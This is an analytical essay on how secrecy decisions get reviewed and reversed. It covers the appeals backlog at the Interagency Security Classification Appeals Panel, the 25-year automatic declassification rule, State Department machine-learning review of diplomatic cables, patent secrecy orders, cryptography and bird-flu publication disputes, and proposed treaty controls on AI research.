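Burr filed two appeals for Navy documents in 2010, and the panel decided them in late 2016. He expected later appeals to take far longer. The wait is long enough to change who uses the system. LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers, counted 1,195 pending appeals in 2024. Three people had filed 820 of them: Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer and historian, filed 424, Burr 269 and Pesavento 127. Fifteen people accounted for 88% of the total. Journalists are mostly absent because few can hold a story for ten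 years.

ISOO has complained that a few appellants monopolise the panel's time. In fiscal 2017 the panel received 577 appeals, the most in its history, and one person filed 450 of them. Burr advises fellow researchers not to contest every small deletion, and the panel may put a first-time appellant ahead of a frequent one. Still, when the panel's staff asked people with pending appeals whether they wanted to continue, nobody withdrew. Because a few researchers file most of the appeals, the panel also rules on fewer kinds of secret than it otherwise might.

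Requesters are responsible for only part of the growth. Of the appeals the panel received in fiscal 2017, 76% arrived because an agency had missed the one-year deadline, up from 18% three years earlier. At the end of that year, agencies had 20,556 requests more than a year old. Nearly all were at the National Archives, which includes the presidential libraries and usually has to consult other agencies before it can release anything. After an appeal reaches the panel, the agency can still delay it by not sending the documents. LLRX found about 400 cases delayed this way, 290 of them from before 2018.

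An agency that misses a deadline keeps its information secret while the requester appeals, but a requester who misses one can lose the appeal. In one case, the FBI did not answer an appeal filed on 24 August 2021 within 180 days, which gave the requester 60 days to appeal to ISCAP. ISCAP rejected that appeal because it did not arrive between 20 February and 21 April 2022. The FBI still had to process the original appeal, but it faced no consequence for not answering, and the requester had lost access to the only body that could have forced a decision.

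An agency that prefers not to release something can therefore get most of what it wants by being slow. I doubt that many delays are deliberate, given how much the agencies have to read, but readers wait just as long either way.

### The notice of August 2026

A panel that decides 33 documents a year can affect the tens of millions of others only if agencies apply its reasoning to them. Roslyn Mazer, who chaired the panel, hoped in 1999 that its decisions would influence many thousands of documents it never saw. The order was too weak for that, because it required agencies only to "consider" the decisions. Burr saw little sign that the CIA or the Defense Department had changed their habits. LLRX compared the panel to an appeal court whose rulings the lower courts ignore, and pointed out that the panel doesn't publish opinions explaining its decisions.

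The panel does have some control over what reviewers keep secret, because it also approves each agency's *declassification guide*, which lists the information they may withhold when records reach a certain age. In its 2019 round, the panel reviewed 23 agencies' guides, narrowed many of the exemptions and told reviewers to take account of information the panel had already released. But these guides apply to old records. Officials mark new documents using separate classification guides, over which the panel had no comparable control.

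On 17 August 2026, ISOO (2026) issued a notice making ISCAP's decisions precedents for classifying the information concerned. Agencies must revise both kinds of guide to match the panel's rulings and follow those rulings when they decide requests and internal challenges. They must also tell the panel about other pending appeals that a decision to release might affect, and requesters can do the same. A guide that sets a fixed period of secrecy no longer counts against the panel's rulings in later cases.

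This addresses the problem of thousands of writers copying one decision. If an agency's guide lists a subject as secret and the panel disagrees, correcting the guide stops the mistake from spreading to new documents, which releasing one old memo would not do. The notice could also counteract the drift in the earlier model, where precedents came only from restrictive decisions and made first reviewers steadily stricter. But a ruling that upholds an agency is also a precedent, so the notice doesn't always favor openness. The panel's precedents will reduce secrecy only if it keeps releasing more than it upholds.

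The notice also lets the panel vote to send back an appeal that exists because an agency missed a deadline. More than half of the pending appeals are of this kind, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, explained in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISCAP's staff must notify the agency within 30 days of the vote. The agency then gets another year to make a first decision, or another 180 days if it owed the requester an answer to an appeal. The case stays on the panel's list while the agency works on it. For new appeals, staff have 30 days to ask the agency for the documents, and the agency has 60 days to send them or explain why it can't.

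Sending cases back is sensible if the agencies then decide them, since a panel that meets monthly can't do the first reading for the whole government. But it could also give an agency that has ignored a request for eight years another year to ignore it. The notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline, and the information stays classified if an agency misses it. Thomas promised that staff would track these cases, ask agencies to confirm that they had updated their guides, and pass the results to ISOO's inspectors. ISOO's earlier inspections give some reason to doubt that this will work. When ISOO went back to six agencies in fiscal 2017, they had fixed only 39% of the faults it had found.

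Thomas also wants the panel to look for cases that could settle many others. Three people account for more than two thirds of the queue, often with appeals on related subjects, so one ruling might settle dozens of them. It is too early to judge the results, because the extra time for overdue cases doesn't begin to run out until 2027.

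## Time limits and automatic declassification

ISCAP releases a record only after somebody has requested it, appealed the refusal and waited, often for years. A time limit requires no request or appeal, because whoever withholds a document also sets a date on which its secrecy ends unless someone renews it. A wrongly withheld paper can then be released even if its author has changed jobs or never knew that the reviewer had made a mistake.

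### The arithmetic of expiry

In the earlier example, a lab with a one-way rule withheld 184 of every 1,000 papers. If it writes 1,000 papers a year and never releases old ones, it will be withholding 1,840 papers after ten years and 3,680 after twenty. With a limit of T years and no renewals, the lab starts releasing papers after T years as fast as it withholds new ones, so the total levels off at 184 × T, or 920 papers for a five-year limit. Reviewers still wrongly withhold as many papers as before, but each for only five years.

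Renewals stretch the average stay. Suppose the lab renews a share r of the papers each time they expire. A paper stays secret for T years, then for another T years with probability r, another T with probability r², and so on, which makes the average stay

T × (1 + r + r² + …) = T / (1 − r)

| Time limit | Average stay, no renewals | Half renewed at each expiry | 90% renewed at each expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
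| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| 25 years | 25 years | 50 years | 250 years |

Yearly review can still keep papers secret for a long time. If a lab renews 90% of its secret papers each year, a paper stays secret for ten years on average, the same as under a five-year limit with half of papers renewed each time. With yearly review, about 35% of the papers would still be secret after ten years. The US government uses yearly renewal for secret patent applications.

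The formula assumes that every paper has the same chance of renewal, but the lab probably has some that nobody will ever agree to release. If these make up 5% of the papers it withholds, the stock of withheld papers will keep growing by about nine a year instead of leveling off. The lab may want to withhold something like the centrifuge blueprint permanently.

The people who decide on renewals have the same incentives as the first reviewer, so the renewal rate r can be high even when few of the documents still matter.

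### The 25-year rule

President Clinton's Executive Order 12958, which took effect in October 1995, gave agencies until 2000 to review their old classified records. After that, records more than 25 years old would be declassified automatically, even if no one had reviewed them. The rule covered only records of permanent historical value, which the National Archives keeps indefinitely.

The agencies weren't ready in time, so Clinton postponed the deadline in 1999. In March 2003 President Bush moved it to the end of 2006, while calling, in ISOO's summary, for a "renewed commitment" to specific deadlines. Since then records have been due for automatic declassification on 31 December of the year they turn 25. President Obama kept the rule in his 2009 order.

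Agencies can exempt information in nine categories, including the identities of human sources, war plans still in effect, and anything that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The test for an exemption is stricter than the test for classification. The original classifier only had to reasonably expect damage, but at 25 years the agency has to expect the harm "clearly and demonstrably". ISCAP must approve each agency's exemptions. Most exempted information comes up for declassification again at 50 years and, if the agency gets another exemption, at 75.

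Many records contain more than one agency's secrets. If a State Department cable quotes a CIA report, State's reviewers can't declassify the CIA's part, so they refer the cable to the CIA, which makes its own decision.

Congress added another check, the Kyl-Lott amendment, in October 1998 out of fear that agencies rushing to meet the deadline would accidentally release nuclear weapons information. It requires agencies to look for that information page by page, unless they have established that a set of records is highly unlikely to contain any.

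ISOO's *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) warned about classification guides that let staff mark new documents as exempt from automatic declassification at 25 years, although the agencies had no authority to do so. A few of these agencies had ISCAP's permission to use the exemptions on old records coming due for declassification, but not on new ones.

### How "automatic" came to mean page by page

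Someone has to find sensitive material before an agency can claim an exemption, refer a paragraph to the CIA or withhold a warhead diagram. A cubic foot of files holds about 2,500 pages, and a single secret page is reason enough to read all of them. Agencies therefore treated the declassification deadline as the date by which they had to finish reading.

ISOO's *2005 Declassification Report* (2005) estimated that agencies still had 155 million pages to review before 31 December 2006. Under the original order, those pages would have lost their classification without review. The deadline did make agencies work faster. They reviewed 56 million pages in fiscal 2004 and 69 million in fiscal 2006, the last full fiscal year before the deadline, but only 51 million in fiscal 2008.

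Automatic declassification still involves a lot of judgment, as ISOO's inspections show. In 2010 inspectors sampled the work of 15 agencies, checking for secrets that reviewers failed to refer to another agency, unnecessary referrals, and exemptions the agency had no right to use. They found almost no referral errors, but four agencies had used improper exemptions. Six agencies scored a perfect 100, and the Air Force scored 50.

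Like the 2016 scores, these are a poor guide to how much an agency releases. The CIA and the Navy both scored 76 in a year when the CIA released about 11% of the pages it reviewed under the automatic programme and the Navy about 82%. But the CIA's files probably contain far more about living sources than the Navy's.

### What happened to the volumes

The 1995 order greatly increased declassification at first. Agencies declassified an average of 12.6 million pages a year from 1980 to 1994, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). They declassified 196 million in fiscal 1996 and, according to ISOO's *1997 Report to the President* (1998), over 204 million the next year. The total for those two years was more than twice the total for 1980 to 1994.

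The total then fell to 127 million pages in fiscal 1999 and 44 million in 2002. The Kyl-Lott amendment became law in the first month of fiscal 1999, and checking each page for nuclear information must have slowed reviewers down. But agencies had probably released the easiest records first, and the later deadline reduced the pressure on them. Some agencies also withdrew records from public access, and in April 2006 the Archivist of the United States announced the results of an audit of these withdrawals.

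The table covers the three bulk programmes together and excludes requests for particular records. The later figures come from the National Archives (2016) for fiscal 2015 and from the National Archives for fiscal 2016.

| Fiscal year | Pages reviewed | Pages released | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 56 million | 28 million | 51% |
| 2006 | 69 million | 38 million | 55% |
| 2010 | 53 million | 29 million | 55% |
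| 2015 | 87 million | 37 million | 42% |
| 2016 | 102 million | 44 million | 43% |

Between 2010 and 2016, agencies nearly doubled the number of pages they reviewed, but the number they released rose by only half. They reviewed 49 million more pages in 2016 than in 2010, and the increase in pages released was about 30% of that number. The later records may have been more sensitive, or the reviewers more cautious, but the totals don't show which.

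In ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023), which covers fiscal 2022, agencies reported 438 million pages under the automatic declassification programme alone. They released 78 million in full and 1.5 million in part, and exempted 129 million. They neither declassified nor exempted the remaining 229 million, just over half of the total. Many of those pages were probably waiting for another agency to decide.

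ISOO had replaced its questionnaire, so the increase does not show that agencies had become four times as productive since 2016. The agencies also reported only 389 full-time staff working on automatic declassification. That comes to about 1.1 million pages a person, or roughly nine pages for every minute of the working year, which is faster than anyone could read them. Reviewers may have passed whole sets of files after sampling them, contractors or software may have done part of the work, or agencies may have counted pages that nobody had opened.

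If the figures are roughly right, reviewers exempted 62% of the pages on which they reached a decision. An agency that exempted 62% of its remaining classified pages every 25 years would keep a page classified for about 65 years on average. The standard for exemption is stricter at 50 years, so the real average should be shorter, at least for pages that reviewers eventually decide on.

### The call to end the system

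In his last annual report, Mark Bradley, who directed ISOO until June 2023, repeated the previous year's recommendation that the President end the present system of automatic declassification. He thought the system "cannot keep up with the millions of existing paper records", let alone the digital ones that agencies create every day, and that most of these records would probably never be declassified.

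Bradley complained that agencies couldn't do the work. He didn't object to time limits as such, but his recommendations didn't include a replacement for the rule. If the rule ended without one, declassifying old records would depend on people requesting them, and a few frequent requesters already dominated ISCAP's queue.

The White House began a review of the whole classification system in June 2022. In its report for fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office noted that the review talks had identified some important improvements but had not led to any new policy. The number of staff working on all kinds of declassification, including requests and court cases, fell from 2,058 in fiscal 2022 to 1,384 in fiscal 2024. About 390 of the remaining staff worked on automatic declassification.

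Digital records make the shortage of reviewers much worse. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the State Department's review of old records, described the problem in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). His reviewers could handle just over one terabyte a year. Clinton's presidential library holds about 4 terabytes of digital records, George W. Bush's holds 80, and Obama's holds 250. The department needs to review only part of these records, but even a tenth of Obama's would take its staff more than twenty years.

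### Letting software read the cables

The State Department responded by training a machine-learning model on its reviewers' past decisions. It started with diplomatic cables, the messages that embassies send home, because they have a uniform format and people had already reviewed several years of them. The model sorts cables into those that State can release, those that State should keep secret, and those the model can't judge with enough confidence.

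Data scientists trained the model on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997. When it marked a cable for release, its decision matched the human reviewers' 99.29% of the time. When it marked one for continued secrecy, the match rate was only 81.43%, because the team had deliberately made it err toward secrecy.

In 2023 the department began reviewing the cables from 1998. Topics and sensitivities had changed, so reviewers first read a sample by hand and the team retrained the model on it. The model then sorted the year's cables in about twenty minutes, which would have taken the staff a year.

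| Result for the 1998 cables | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State has no reason to keep it secret | 72,891 | 60% |
| Keep secret | 1,427 | 1% |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 39% |

If the error rates from the test held, a human reviewer would have withheld about 500 of the cables marked for release and released about 265 of those marked for secrecy. Reviewers checked the results, and Charlston wrote that they would confirm every decision to keep a cable secret. By contrast, under a one-way rule in an AI lab, a second reader sees only clearances.

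Most of the undecided cables were ones that experts might also disagree about or that needed more information. The model also handled other agencies' secrets poorly, so software has not yet removed the delays that referrals cause.

Eric Stein, a senior State Department official, gave a single accuracy figure for the model, saying it was 97% as accurate as humans, Federal News Network reported. He attributed part of the remaining 3% to faulty data. The model cost about $400,000 to develop. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reported that the software had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and cut the number that people needed to read by 80%.

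All these accuracy figures measure agreement with earlier reviewers. If those reviewers were too cautious, a model that copies them perfectly will make the same overly cautious decisions faster. Training on their decisions doesn't correct the overly cautious guidance that ISOO suspected in 2016. But the model can expose decisions that don't fit the reviewers' usual pattern, and Charlston acknowledged that the software was drawing attention to human errors and inconsistencies.

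The savings should matter more as the volume grows. State reviewed just over 100,000 cables in 2023 and expects to have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. Emails and their attachments will be harder to review because they lack the cables' tidy format. Other agencies are further behind. The CIA demonstrated its own declassification tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) in July 2025, and according to *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (2026), the board was still discussing a briefing on an automated classification system from the Air Force.

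### The 9/11 records

On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the government released records the board had been asking for. They came from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks and wanted its records to be as public as possible. One was a 7,000-word summary of what the President's daily intelligence briefings had contained about al-Qaeda and Osama bin Laden in the three years before the attacks. The others were notes of the commission's interviews with five officials, including Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser at the time, and George Tenet, who ran the CIA.

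The 25-year rule doesn't explain the release of the commission's interviews and summary, which date from 2003 and 2004 and won't reach the limit until about 2029. The briefings behind the summary were reaching the limit. Any from 1998 to 2000 had already passed it, and presumably stayed classified under an exemption. The CIA released 71 of these briefings on the same day, after its director decided to declassify them.

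Persistence and politics led to the release that the rule had not produced. The board appealed to ISCAP for the summary in 2022, but four years passed without a release. On 30 June 2026 the board wrote to President Trump, and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, told ISCAP to review the records. The panel was still working on them on 1 September, when the board published *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), and they were public ten days later.

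According to that post, the board asked for a summary because reviewing every briefing the commission had read would have meant going through many very sensitive records at several agencies. A released summary would also help researchers decide which briefings to request. This was a sensible use of scarce reviewers' time, but it depended on having a board with access to the White House choose the records.

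According to PIDB's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026), the release followed nearly two decades of advocacy. The board also wanted the interviews with President Clinton and Vice President Gore, but its list of released interviews does not include them. It acknowledged that other records still needed review.

### When the date arrives and nobody has acted

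The 25-year rule puts pressure on some agencies. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), written by State Department data scientists, described failing to review a year's cables on time as a national security risk. An unread cable would lose its classification at the end of the year, even if it named a source, so the department had a strong reason to pay for the software. With the 9/11 summary, by contrast, doing nothing kept the information secret, and the people who wanted it had to do the work.

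An AI lab with a time limit would face the same choice about papers that nobody has reread by the deadline. Suppose the lab in the example sets a two-year limit, and 184 papers come due each year, but its reviewers can reread only 100. If unread papers stay secret, then even if reviewers release everything they reread, the stock grows by at least 84 papers a year and reaches 1,040 after ten years. Shortening the limit to one year wouldn't slow the growth.

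If unread papers are released instead, the number of withheld papers levels off, but some dangerous ones get out. A quarter of the papers the lab withheld were dangerous, so if reviewers choose what to reread at random, the lab releases about 21 dangerous papers a year without rereading them. Some will have become harmless by then because another group has published the same result, and reviewers could lower the number further by rereading the most worrying papers first. The remaining risk would still give the lab good reason to hire more reviewers or withhold fewer papers. It has less reason to do either if unread papers stay secret, because only outside readers lose out if it falls further behind each year.

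## Secrecy review of outside research: patents, cryptography and virology

The State Department's software reads cables that the government wrote itself. Government reviewers have also judged work that inventors and scientists wanted to publish, including patent applications, cryptography papers in the 1980s and two studies of bird flu. Their position is much closer to that of a reviewer in an AI lab.

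### Patents: an order that lasts a year

To get a patent, an inventor has to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled reader to make it. A foreign army might find that description useful, so the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop its publication. Patent Office staff compare new applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send the matches to the defence agencies. The current list is classified, but *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reproduces part of the 1971 list, which covers solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents.

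Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the agency that reads a patent application believes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents "shall order that the invention be kept secret". The inventor may not tell anyone about it. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, a short talk by a practising patent attorney, puts the penalty for publishing at a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

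An inventor can petition the Commissioner to lift a secrecy order and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. These appeals can lead to release, but the law makes it easier to keep an invention secret. The Commissioner must impose an order when an agency asks and renew it when the agency asks again, but "may" lift it, and isn't required to, once the agency tells him that secrecy is no longer needed. It is unclear from the statutory section whether the Secretary can lift an order that the agency still wants. Nestor thinks a petition is unlikely to succeed because applicants may not know why the agency picked their invention. According to Hansen, an inventor can't ask a court to lift the order. Inventors can claim compensation, but a House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

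The remaining safeguard is a time limit. A peacetime secrecy order lasts at most a year, and the agency can renew it only if it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. During wars and declared national emergencies, orders can stay in force without renewal.

### How often agencies let an order lapse

The Patent Office reports its secrecy order totals every year, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects them up to fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, Hansen gives 6,543 orders in force. The numbers of orders imposed and lifted that year come from an unsourced web page, bikepaths.vercel.app's *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), but they fit the other totals exactly.

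| Fiscal year | In force at the start | Imposed | Lifted | In force at the end | Implied renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,878 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 99.9% |
| 2021 | 5,915 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 100% |
| 2022 | 5,976 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 99.9% |
| 2023 | 6,057 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 99.6% |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 99.4% |
| 2025 | 6,471 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 99.5% |

The renewal rate is the share of orders in force at the start of the year that agencies did not lift, assuming that none of the lifted orders was new that year. At a rate of 99.5%, the renewal formula from the previous section gives an average of 200 years in force. This is not a forecast, because agencies could lift many orders at once if circumstances changed. According to the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, the Patent Office lifted 6,575 wartime orders after the Second World War, although nearly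 2,400 were in force again by 1951. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that agencies lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018, still only 1.3% of the total.

A high renewal rate doesn't prove overclassification. Most of these inventions come from government employees or contractors, and a weapon design can stay sensitive for decades. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 orders that agencies imposed from 2020 to 2024. But nobody outside the government can check whether the orders still in force are justified. Agencies have little reason to reconsider an order, because each year they are reaffirming their own judgment that the invention is dangerous, and the patent office can't refuse the renewal.

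Release may also come too late to help the inventor. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether anyone had patented the inventions released in 2018, the Patent Office had no record of it.

### Why so few applications are stopped

Secrecy orders restrict a tiny share of patent applications. Squires (2026), the director of the Patent Office, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025. There were 102 new orders that year, or about one for every 4,700 applications. Even in 2024, when the Navy and the Air Force together requested 281 orders, the share was about one in 1,300. Private inventors received 18 orders in 2025, or one for every 26,000 applications.

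*Invention Secrecy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the mildest of those orders ban export but allow other disclosure for legitimate business purposes. These orders made up 145 of the 356 new ones in 2024. An inventor still doesn't get a patent while one is in force.

The share is low largely because the defence agencies never see most applications. Cliffipedia's encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* reports that as of 1997 the military imposed orders on 5% to 10% of the applications it reviewed. If that is still true, the 102 orders of 2025 came from between 1,000 and 2,000 applications, less than half a per cent of the total. The list of subjects removes nearly all the harmless applications before a cautious official has to judge them. *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (IPWatchdog, 2025) covers a lawsuit in which a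 former commissioner declared that only a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 people in the Commissioner's office work on secrecy.

An AI lab can't easily copy the patent system's method of screening applications against a list of sensitive subjects. Most patent applications have nothing to do with weapons, but a lab's list would have to cover work that makes models more capable, which is much of what the lab does.

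Secrecy orders can also come too late to keep an invention secret. American law lets inventors publish up to a year before filing for a patent, and since 2013 it has allowed more kinds of foreign disclosure before filing. Nestor argues that this has made the orders less effective, because people abroad may have already read what the government is trying to keep secret.

### Cryptography: the author had the last word

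Until the 1970s, most serious work on codes in the United States took place inside the government. When university researchers took up the subject, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, became worried. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at an upcoming conference might violate weapons export rules. In 1978 the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two encryption devices, one by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and one by a group of private inventors in Seattle. The inventors complained to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months.

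The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then called publicly for some control over cryptography papers. In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary system. Researchers would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to make changes or not to publish. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but researchers would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary review would damage the field.

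Accounts of the system describe very few objections, but this is harder to check than the patent figures because the NSA published no comparable yearly totals. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because an author who expected an objection could keep the paper from the NSA. The agency therefore probably saw the less controversial part of the field.

The NSA's best-known objection concerned two encryption methods that Ralph Merkle designed at Xerox. Xerox sent his paper on them to the NSA in 1989, and the agency asked it not to publish. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year. The system was voluntary, but a company that depended on government contracts was in a weaker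 position to refuse than a professor. An employee of an AI company may find it similarly hard to refuse a request from the legal department.

Mandatory controls continued alongside the voluntary system. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, put a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity that Adi Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel. The inventors were not Americans and had already lectured on the method in several countries. The government withdrew the order about two months later, after the case attracted attention.

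Export law was a more lasting obstacle, since it treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts would treat limits on AI research, describes the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption algorithm as an academic project and couldn't freely teach or publish it. He sued, and a district court agreed that the licensing rules restrained his speech. The case never became binding precedent, but it let a judge outside the government agencies review whether the restriction was justified, which the Invention Secrecy Act does not clearly provide for.

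### Bird flu: a board that changed its mind

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily between humans. In 2011 two groups with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

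The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the flu papers. In December 2011 it announced that the board had recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the government backed it, and the journals held the papers while they considered what to do. In January 2012 flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in this kind of research, and it lasted a year.

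On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Since December, the authors had rewritten the papers and made their results clearer. Early reports had suggested that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air, but those animals survived. The board also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds, and it received a classified briefing on the risks. It concluded that the revised papers didn't appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse.

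The board's December plan depended on giving the full details privately to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Nobody had a workable system for that, and in February a meeting of mostly flu experts at the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set one up quickly. By March, the board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from the people who monitored the virus.

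Critics attacked both decisions. Many virologists thought the first hid useful information about a natural threat, and pointed out that Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, objected to the second. In a leaked letter, he complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce its outcome, with speakers who mostly had an interest in publication. His complaint is a reasonable warning about appeals for release, because the authors came to explain their work and nobody present had a comparable stake in keeping it secret.

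The Dutch government could have stopped the paper even if the American board had approved it from the start. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised version to *Science*. He protested but applied, and received the licence in April.

### What went with restriction and what went with release

| | Who decided | What an author could do | Share restricted | Reversals |
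|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | A defence agency, with legal force | Petition, then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | About 1 application in 4,700 in 2025 | About 1 order in 200 a year |
| Cryptography papers | The author, after hearing from the NSA | Publish anyway | Apparently very few of those sent in | Seldom needed |
| Bird flu papers | Journals and authors, on the advice of a board that the government backed | Revise the paper and return to the board | Both papers at first | Both, within about three months |

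How much reviewers restrict is separate from how readily they reverse themselves. Patent reviewers restrict a very small share of applications but hardly ever lift those restrictions. The biosecurity board restricted both papers it reviewed, then dropped both restrictions by the spring.

The narrow subject list in the patent system and the author's freedom in the cryptography system both seem to keep restrictions few. The list leaves reviewers no chance to make a mistake about most patent applications. A cryptography reviewer must persuade the author, and a vague fear probably isn't enough to do that. These systems dealt with different risks, though, and some of the difference in restrictions must come from the material itself.

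Whether a secrecy decision is reversed seems to depend on who may reconsider it. The defence agency that requests a patent secrecy order also decides whether to end it, and never has to answer the inventor's arguments. The biosecurity board reconsidered the same papers with new text and new evidence, and had members who were willing to vote differently. It had no agency's secrets to protect, and hundreds of scientists could debate its decision because the papers' existence was already public.

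Publicity also came before the withdrawal of the orders on Davida, the Seattle inventors and Shamir. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because inventors who are confident that their work is harmless are the most likely to call a newspaper, and the cases of those who stay silent under an order aren't available for comparison. Still, an agency that changes its mind within weeks of press coverage probably didn't have a strong case for the order.

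### Secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons is *born secret*, meaning that it becomes "Restricted Data" without any review as soon as somebody thinks of it. This applies even if that person works at a university and has never seen a government document. The information stays restricted until officials decide to release it, so a scientist who hears nothing from the government still can't publish.

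Physicists tried secrecy before the government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others held back several papers. According to a history of classification cited by Mark and Scher, the most important of these reported a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. It's hard to find a better example of a paper that was worth withholding. But withholding it was valuable because the Germans made a mistake that the paper would have corrected, and the people who withheld it could not have known that.

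In 1954 Congress added the design of weapons to the definition of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. It also loosened the test for release, from whether publication would harm national defence at all to whether it would create an "undue risk", and directed officials to encourage the spread of scientific information. The Department of Energy keeps a list of what it has declassified since 1946, much of which physicists could have worked out for themselves. But officials mostly release whole topics, and nobody can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel over a nuclear secret.

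A court has directly considered the born-secret rule only once. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. As with Merkle's paper, the dispute ended when someone else published. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

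### Proposals to review AI research the same way

Several recent papers use these systems as models for AI. Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which government agencies could classify AI research and scientists could publish their findings once the government declassified them. They call the policy sound but don't argue for giving it priority. Much of the paper is about whether courts would uphold the policy.

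According to the study, the government would probably find it difficult to defend using classification to stop a scientist from publishing. Courts would treat this as a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it happens. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and the study concludes that this would require hard evidence. That burden is the main protection for authors in the scheme, but it helps only those who can afford to go to court, and by then the dispute may have lasted years.

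The study is more specific about government licences for releasing AI models. Courts reviewing a licensing scheme would look for clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government. For classified research, the study relies on existing procedures under the nuclear model and doesn't design an appeal for authors.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on AI that would surpass humans at every cognitive task. They work at MIRI, which stopped publishing its own results by default in 2018. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is needed here because limits on chips alone would soon stop working. Better algorithms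 cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI about threefold each year, so after five years at that rate a developer would need less than half a per cent of the original computation.

Under the treaty, an international Research Controls division would label sensitive research either *controlled* (allowed but monitored) or *prohibited*. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research, including its publication and teaching. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

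This draft provides a partial way to reverse restrictions. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or move the boundary between the categories, and the division could change its definitions when conditions changed. This could free a whole field at once, but it would help much less with a single wrongly withheld paper. The article on research sets no deadline for an answer and gives the author no second reviewer. The division that drew the boundary would consider the request to move it, although countries would each have a representative there. The treaty is also meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly for decades, so authors could not count on it expiring soon.

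*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries and companies are obeying a treaty that restricts such research. One is review before publication, in which organisations doing controlled research would submit their results and inspectors, perhaps helped by automated classifiers, would check them for prohibited research. The paper cites the born-secret rule and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. It acknowledges that officials could misuse these measures to suppress legitimate research, or apply them badly and damage research that was never restricted. It does not set out an appeal process for authors whose papers the inspectors block.

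That omission is understandable because the paper is about catching violations and leaves open what a treaty should prohibit. But both precedents leave the decision to end secrecy largely with the officials who wanted it, and anyone who copies them without adding an appeal will probably do the same. The patent figures give a fair idea of the likely result. Automated review could make this worse, because a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless method would flag every later paper that uses it, in every country that runs the same software.

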